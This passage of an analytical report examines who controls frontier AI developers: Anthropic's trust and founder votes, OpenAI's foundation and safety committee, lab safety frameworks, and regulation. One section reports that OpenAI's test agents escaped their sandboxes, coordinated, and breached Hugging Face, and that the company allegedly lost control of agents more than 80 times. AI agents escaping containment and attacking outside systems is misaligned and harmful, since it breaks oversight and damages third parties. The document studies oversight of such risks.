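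The Class F share can end, unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes the Class F share back without payment after a further 450 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year.

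### How the trust fills its seats

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Founder LLC's votes decide the other three seats. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of those three, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that outside investors usually buy in a private company, elected the third, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). With the listing, outside investors therefore lost the only seat they had filled on their own.

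Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In late October 2026 there were four of them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined that month

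The fifth seat was empty, and the list no longer included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the original trustees, left in 2024. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees need to judge whether their directors are asking management the right questions. This doesn't require being able to test a model, but it is harder for people new to the subject.

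The trustees cannot cancel a contract or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To remove Dario Amodei, they would first have to elect directors willing to vote him out, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also says. To stop a compute contract, they would likewise have to elect directors willing to stop it, which could take longer than signing the contract.

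Advance notice is supposed to give the trust time to act. In loops, the examples of events requiring notice are Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model and a majority of its shares changing hands. Both concern control of the company or its technology rather than decisions to buy compute or start a training run, though the full list may be longer.

Bilanz describes a stronger power that lets the trust block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. This may be an undisclosed veto, or it may just be what the trust's directors can do when they vote together. The second reading fits the prospectus better.

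### An empty seat and a casting vote

The trust's appointees form a majority of the board only if the trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. By loops' count, the trust had then chosen three of the six remaining directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were the two Amodeis and Razavi. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

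Suppose management had proposed a large compute contract that summer, and the trust's three directors had opposed it while the other three supported it. Dario Amodei could have used his casting vote to approve his own management's proposal. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who also opposed the contract, it would have failed four votes to three.

There is no sign that the directors split like this in 2026, and the trust could have removed the risk at any time by appointing a director. Still, the trust left a quarter of its main power, electing directors, unused for more than four months while Anthropic prepared the largest share sale in history. It is unclear whether the casting vote remained in place after the listing.

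When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. If loops is right about who chose them, the trust can replace the entire committee.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on its committee for board nominations and governance. At most companies, this committee proposes candidates for the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has also allowed the president to help choose board candidates.

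### Who can change the trust?

Published accounts differ on how the trust can be amended or dissolved. The oldest, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), describes three ways. First, the trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this option should no longer be available. Third, a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, and the size of the required supermajority was to grow over time.

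Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out the rights of each class of share, is a separate obstacle. In the version that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined in 2024, changing the provisions on the trust's shares required a set level of shareholder support and the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two of the trust's appointees could have blocked the change.

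Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new text that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz claims that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. He is probably referring to Class E, which gives employees a vote on specified protections, according to Popular AI. If so, the founders cannot overrule the trust unless the employees agree.

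These accounts can all be true, because the certificate protects the Class T share, while the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. Shareholders who could not alter the share might still be able to amend the agreement, including how trustees are chosen or what they may do. It is uncertain exactly what majority this has required since the listing, and whether Class F votes count towards it.

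That second uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that an override takes 75% of the general votes and that Class F counts. The founders start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of all the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. Outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they could never reach 75% without the founders. The trust would then be very safe from investors but much less safe from the people who run the company.

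### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that outsiders did not know the terms. The post also expressed confusion about a rule that lets the company and groups of long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement. Such a rule has a legitimate use, because a trust that serves a purpose rather than named people needs someone who can go to court if the trustees ignore that purpose. But those who hold this right at Anthropic have their own financial interests, and the public cannot enforce the agreement.

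Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors need accountability and incentives, as well as legal permission, to balance profit and purpose when a decision's consequences would reach far beyond the company. A director chosen by the trust has less to fear from a shareholder who wants a model released. The shareholders' power to override the trustees is meant as a failsafe in case they behave badly. Such a failsafe has some merit, because without it a few people who answer to nobody could do great damage to a company worth more than $1 trillion.

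The trust has some power. It has appointed several directors, and removing its powers would take an open fight among the shareholders of a listed company. But as far as outsiders know, the trust has never removed a director, and its appointees have never outvoted management on a scaling decision. The override could also work without being used, because trustees who expect to lose a vote have a reason to avoid the dispute.

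When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But the trust is a useful check only if the directors it appoints would dismiss a chief executive in some circumstances.

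### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds the models and signs the compute contracts. Microsoft, SoftBank and the other investors do not elect any of these directors. The foundation has no shareholders, and its own directors choose their successors.

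When OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, the boards of its foundation and its company were almost identical. The only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

This overlap made the foundation's power to remove the company's directors nearly meaningless. If they approved a reckless compute contract, the foundation could dismiss them only if they voted, as its directors, for their own removal. Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on both boards.

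When OpenAI restructured, it committed to having at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board within a year, by 28 October 2026. Kolter already met that condition, so OpenAI needed only one more. It is unclear whether it found one. Even if it did, two outsiders on a foundation board of about nine could ask awkward questions and have their dissent recorded, but they would lose any vote in which the other directors stuck together.

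Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also has money at stake. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring and pays for its charitable work largely out of that stake. If its directors held back a profitable model, they would reduce the value of the foundation's main asset. They might do it anyway, but this financial interest makes them a poor first choice for neutral overseers.

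### Founder votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The other large American developers leave the choice of directors to shareholders, but give their founders extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to the trading platform Webull. At Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half in 2025. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that SpaceX's stock market listing later that year concentrated power in Musk's hands.

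| Company | Who elects directors | Who removes them | Who can change the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, four seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust | Accounts differ: with the trust's consent, or by a large enough vote of others |
| Anthropic, three seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% for Founder LLC | Same vote | Board and shareholders, with Founder LLC's majority |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | Needs the foundation's agreement |
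| Meta | Shareholders, with about 60% for Zuckerberg | Same vote | Board and shareholders, with Zuckerberg's majority |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with just over half for Page and Brin | Same vote | Board and shareholders, with the two founders' majority |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Shareholders, with Musk dominant | Same vote | Board and shareholders, with Musk dominant |

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder, so he both proposes spending and chooses the directors who review it. He can remove a director who opposes a new data centre. The same is true of Elon Musk at SpaceX. Alphabet is a little different because neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin has a voting majority alone, and neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, needs the support of both the board and the founders.

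### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The practical argument for giving them voting control is that investors who want faster growth cannot vote out directors for delaying a model, and a hostile buyer cannot acquire control on the stock market. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve this control. Later investors could read the terms before they bought.

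The argument against founder control is that shareholders lose a check on the people spending their money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Shareholders also care about more than profit. For years Meta resisted activist investors who tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it. Meta might have listened sooner if shareholders could have outvoted its founder.

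Founder-controlled companies have done well for investors on average. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors are more willing to give up votes when a company looks exceptional, so the founders' extra votes may not have caused the better returns. Returns also don't measure whether a company stuck to its mission.

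Founder control relieves pressure from shareholders to scale, but at Anthropic a good deal of the pressure seems to come from management. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The founders chose that plan, and they run the company, which signed compute contracts to carry it out. By contrast, some of the investors in OpenAI's latest funding round wanted to put in less money.

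Spreading the votes over seven people helps a little, because a chief executive who needs four votes has to explain his decisions to someone, which Zuckerberg does not. However, the seven left OpenAI together, some have known one another for more than a decade, and they are central to the company's operations, so they are unlikely to review their own decisions very independently. Founder control lets Anthropic slow down if its founders want to. If they don't, only the four directors whom the trust elects have the votes to make them do so from inside the company, provided that the trust fills all four seats.

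## Who inside the company approves a training run or a release on safety grounds?

A model can gain a dangerous ability between board meetings, so staff and executives make most safety decisions. Directors and trustees get involved late, if at all. The company's safety framework sets out who tests a model, who makes a recommendation and who decides.

### Astra's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "high" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "critical" threshold needs them during development.

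OpenAI staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can release the model against the group's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

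OpenAI applied this process to its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests had shown large gains in coding and hacking. From these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, and it paused some of the model's training and testing.

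The framework contains no safeguards for critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI designated Astra as critical without having made that update. When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, its reviewers had no published standard for judging whether that was safe, although they did have a rule for when to stop.

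OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November it was describing a fuller process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. If "may" means that the group's review is optional, a model could advance on the assurance of the team that built it. The rewritten framework should state whether the review is required.

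There is also some doubt about who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, had begun to evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

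### A model like Astra at other developers

At Anthropic, two executives would probably decide what to do with such a model. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, jointly made the final decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He and the chief executive therefore also hold two of the seven votes in Founder LLC.

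Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has centred on Risk Reports. These need approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic argues from marginal risk, the comparison with competitors' models. Anthropic could hardly make that argument about a model well ahead of its competitors. It would have to argue that its safeguards were good enough on their own, which does not require the special approval. The board and the trust are therefore least likely to be asked for approval when the model is the most advanced in the world.

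The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Staff run early-warning tests during development. If a model reaches a level, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate corporate governance function" must accept the safety case before external release. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples of reviewers, but the September version names none. Outsiders cannot tell who would decide on a model like Astra, or whether that person is also responsible for the model's commercial success.

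Meta's February 2025 framework commits it to stop developing a model that would make a catastrophe possible if Meta cannot reduce the danger enough. At a lower level of risk, Meta can continue developing the model but not release it. Senior managers make these decisions. xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on fixed test scores. For example, a model must lie in fewer than half of its answers on a test that pressures it to lie. xAI also assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, but they are also employees.

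| Developer and version | Who decides | Who else must agree or can reverse it | Where required review starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or his delegate | Safety and Security Committee or board can step in | Internal deployment, or development for critical models |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody; board and trust receive the decision | During training |
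| Anthropic, since 2026 | Management | Board and trust, for some Risk Reports | Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unnamed governance function | Nobody named | Release, or large internal use if the model could speed up AI research |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior managers | Nobody named | Development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Management | Nobody named | Mainly release |

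OpenAI's committee is the only overseer in the table with standing power to reject management's decision on any model. Anthropic's trust is more independent of management but has a say in a narrower range of decisions.

### The gap before internal deployment

The riskiest period may come before any of these approvals. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, inside sandboxes meant to seal them off from outside systems. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

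A review before release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during testing. The decisions that mattered were smaller ones about whether to continue the test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Each time, somebody at OpenAI decided to continue with a dangerous model, and it is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about either decision.

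The Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI uses internally. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for covering misalignment in these models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. But it criticised the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Two reviewers could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

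The law gives this early period less protection than OpenAI's own policy does. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. It mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it omits both the promise to stop development at the critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this weaker framework, but its reasons for following the first are mostly reputational.

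OpenAI (2026) answered part of this criticism when it published the document, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including internal practices that go further than the law. A company can reasonably keep stricter rules for itself than it wants a court to enforce, but it can relax those rules more easily, and nobody outside could make it follow them.

Even when a commitment is binding, its wording matters, and the developer that wrote it gets the first chance to interpret it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim and, according to a later update from Fortune, said a passage in its safety report on the model was meant to clarify ambiguous language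 in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI now wants review to begin earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. At the time, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules. Because the requirement would apply to continuing a run, the first stretch of training could still go ahead without the documentation.

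Monitoring covers part of the gap because an alarm, though not an approval, gives someone the chance to stop a run. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and test of a model at least as capable as Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In a simulation of the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, which would have been more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the simulation knowing how the July attack had gone, so the system may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

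### No one approves the budget on safety grounds

None of these frameworks requires safety approval for the size or budget of a training run. Anthropic's 2024 version came closest. It required new tests, but not safety approval, once a model had used four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as the last model to go through full testing.

The stage at which a framework first requires approval affects how much the developer has already paid by then. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a $10 billion compute contract, has a framework that covers only public release, the first required approval comes in month 31, after it has paid $2.05 billion. With a rule on internal deployment, the first approval comes in month 29, after $1.75 billion. With a rule that requires approval halfway through training, it comes in month 26, after $1.3 billion.

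There are decent reasons not to make safety staff approve budgets. A larger run does not always produce a more dangerous model, and better algorithms can make a small run dangerous. Tests measure what reviewers care about. But reviewers can know a run's size before it starts, whereas they only get test results after the company has spent some of the money. One compromise would be to let the company sign a contract for compute, but require it to describe its safeguards before using that compute for a run above a certain size.

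A safety team that can require monitoring can make a training run more expensive, even though it has no say over the budget. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, which would be about $100 million on a run that would otherwise cost $500 million.

### The joint board with Microsoft

By 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with representatives from both companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest corporate investor and sold products built on its models. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability level, and GPT-4 was one of the models the board reviewed.

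This consent rule gave people outside OpenAI a say over its models, and people outside Microsoft a say over its products. The rule was weak because both companies stood to make money from the same release. In one case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the board had approved it.

The board's current status is unclear. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California describes OpenAI's safety oversight in some detail but doesn't mention the board, so California has no promise from OpenAI to keep it. The board may still exist, since the agreement would not necessarily have mentioned a contract with Microsoft.

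### What the Safety and Security Committee can refuse

The powers of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee rest partly on two October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. After reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, both agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fuller published text, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms.

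Under the California memorandum, the committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even if the model is below the thresholds that would normally prevent release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive all the information the directors regularly get.

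The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds matters a lot because the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for a critical model. If the committee could only enforce the framework, it could not have required any safeguards for Astra. With the broader power, it could have demanded its own conditions or refused the release.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training. The committee could argue that its remit includes development, so stopping a run is a safeguard it may require. The company could reply that the memorandum describes halting a release as the most the committee can do. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority.

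The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the committee has a right of consent or a veto. The term "approval right" suggests consent, but the power to halt a release sounds more like a veto. The memorandum adds only that the right should match "current practice" before the restructuring, but that practice was not public either.

The committee also needs people who can interpret the test results. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's releases.

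The foundation has the power to fix the staffing problem. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and technology that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

### Directors may not consider profit

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", whereas directors of most other public benefit corporations may balance profit against purpose. The rule covers the company board's own decisions on these issues and everything the Safety and Security Committee does.

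Suppose a six-month delay would make a model safer but cost OpenAI $15 billion in revenue. A director of OpenAI would have to ignore the lost revenue, whereas a director of Anthropic facing the same choice could weigh it against the danger. The OpenAI director could still argue that the company needs the money to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead serves humanity. Some people at AI companies sincerely believe this, so a judge would struggle to tell the argument from an excuse for protecting revenue.

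The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it defines them. Releasing Astra surely counts as one, but a contract for the compute to train its successor would probably be treated as an ordinary business decision, although it shapes what OpenAI will build. If so, the directors may consider profit when they approve the contract, even though they must ignore it when they review the model.

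Shareholders have some influence over directors who take the rule seriously. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow share ownership and the foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That would be hard, but it gets easier if new investors dilute the foundation's stake.

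Besides its shares, the foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the $500 billion valuation at the restructuring would value the company at about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The warrant gives the foundation another reason to favour speed, although the committee's members may not consider it when they review a model.

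### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material cut in the foundation's rights, including its sole right to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

California can hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the notice period isn't fixed. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

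OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of plans to weaken its overseers. It does not have to notify them in advance of a training run, a release or a compute contract, even if the overseers are about to approve a dangerous one.

California's officials could learn more from meetings. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to them every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations before these meetings. However, the California Attorney General did not secure regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee itself.

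California evidently found the information it received inadequate, and on 16 November 2026 it sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these claims.

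The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies that never signed a memorandum. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

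### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments.

| Rating | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

OpenAI received three ratings of potential breach and none of clear breach. The potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the foundation's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The case on the mission-only rule is the weakest, because a serious accident does not show that directors put profit first. They may have misjudged the danger or never heard about it. The "presumed" ratings are not strong evidence in OpenAI's favour. For example, the committee's approval right is rated "presumed" because there is no sign that OpenAI has removed it, even though the contract is secret.

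The committee has since gained expertise. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment would also fulfil OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only the foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

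The best evidence of what the committee has done is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. At other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

But there is no public record of how long the delays lasted, which models they affected, or what changed as a result. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much. OpenAI has also said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. This is awkward for the committee because a thorough investigation would have to examine what the committee itself knew before July.

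## What can governments and regulators stop or delay?

The agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached in 2025 cover only OpenAI. Other developers answer to general AI laws and to officials who control resources they need, such as electricity. The weakest power that governments have is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish or report information. An audit rule lets an outsider check that information. Notice and consent work as they do inside a company. The strongest power is prohibition, which lets an authority forbid a decision or reverse one that has already taken effect.

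Most AI laws rely on disclosure and apply when a model is released. Two of the most forceful American interventions of 2026 relied on other powers. The Commerce Department used export law to take a model offline, and Texas delayed new data centres by refusing to connect them to the grid.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite being above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as risky.

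Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Commission guidance asks developers to estimate a large run's compute before starting it, so the notice can arrive early in the run. But the Commission cannot refuse the run, and the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

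The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue for 2026, so its maximum fine on that revenue would be $1.05 billion, or about nine days of its cash burn that year.

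A recall would probably worry a developer more than a fine, because the developer would lose its European customers for that model. It could still sell the model elsewhere. It could also keep using the model internally, because the Act may not cover purely internal use that isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption might apply to a model used only to help build the next one.

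The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, covers more stages of a model's development and use. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

The code also asks the management body to divide up responsibility for these risks. A board committee or an independent body oversees the work, managers own particular risks, and someone provides assurance through internal or external checks. A senior executive, who cannot also run research or product development, supports and monitors the process. The company must give all of them enough staff, money, information and compute. These rules are sensible for a company that wants to be careful, but the company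 still decides what counts as an acceptable risk.

### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

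SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable but doesn't give California a right to approve the model. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied, so critics objected when OpenAI wrote a weaker framework for legal purposes than the one it says it follows. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every 15 minutes at its 2026 rate of revenue.

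New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to register with a new state office, publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments brought the law closer to SB 53 and replaced that prohibition with disclosure requirements.

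Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring safety audits, a feature that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out. An auditor can discover that a developer isn't following its framework, which a state official reading only the published version might miss. An audit delays a release only if the developer needs a satisfactory result before releasing the model. If audits are annual, the model may have been on sale for months before the audit begins.

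Crowell & Moring report that California also created a process for validating AI auditors in the autumn of 2026. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. Two California measures deal with this subject. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have had auditors enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models. Neither original version required developers to get the state's permission for a training run or a release.

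### How export controls took Fable 5 offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing officials to design a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The order specified that nothing in the section on this review authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two new models.

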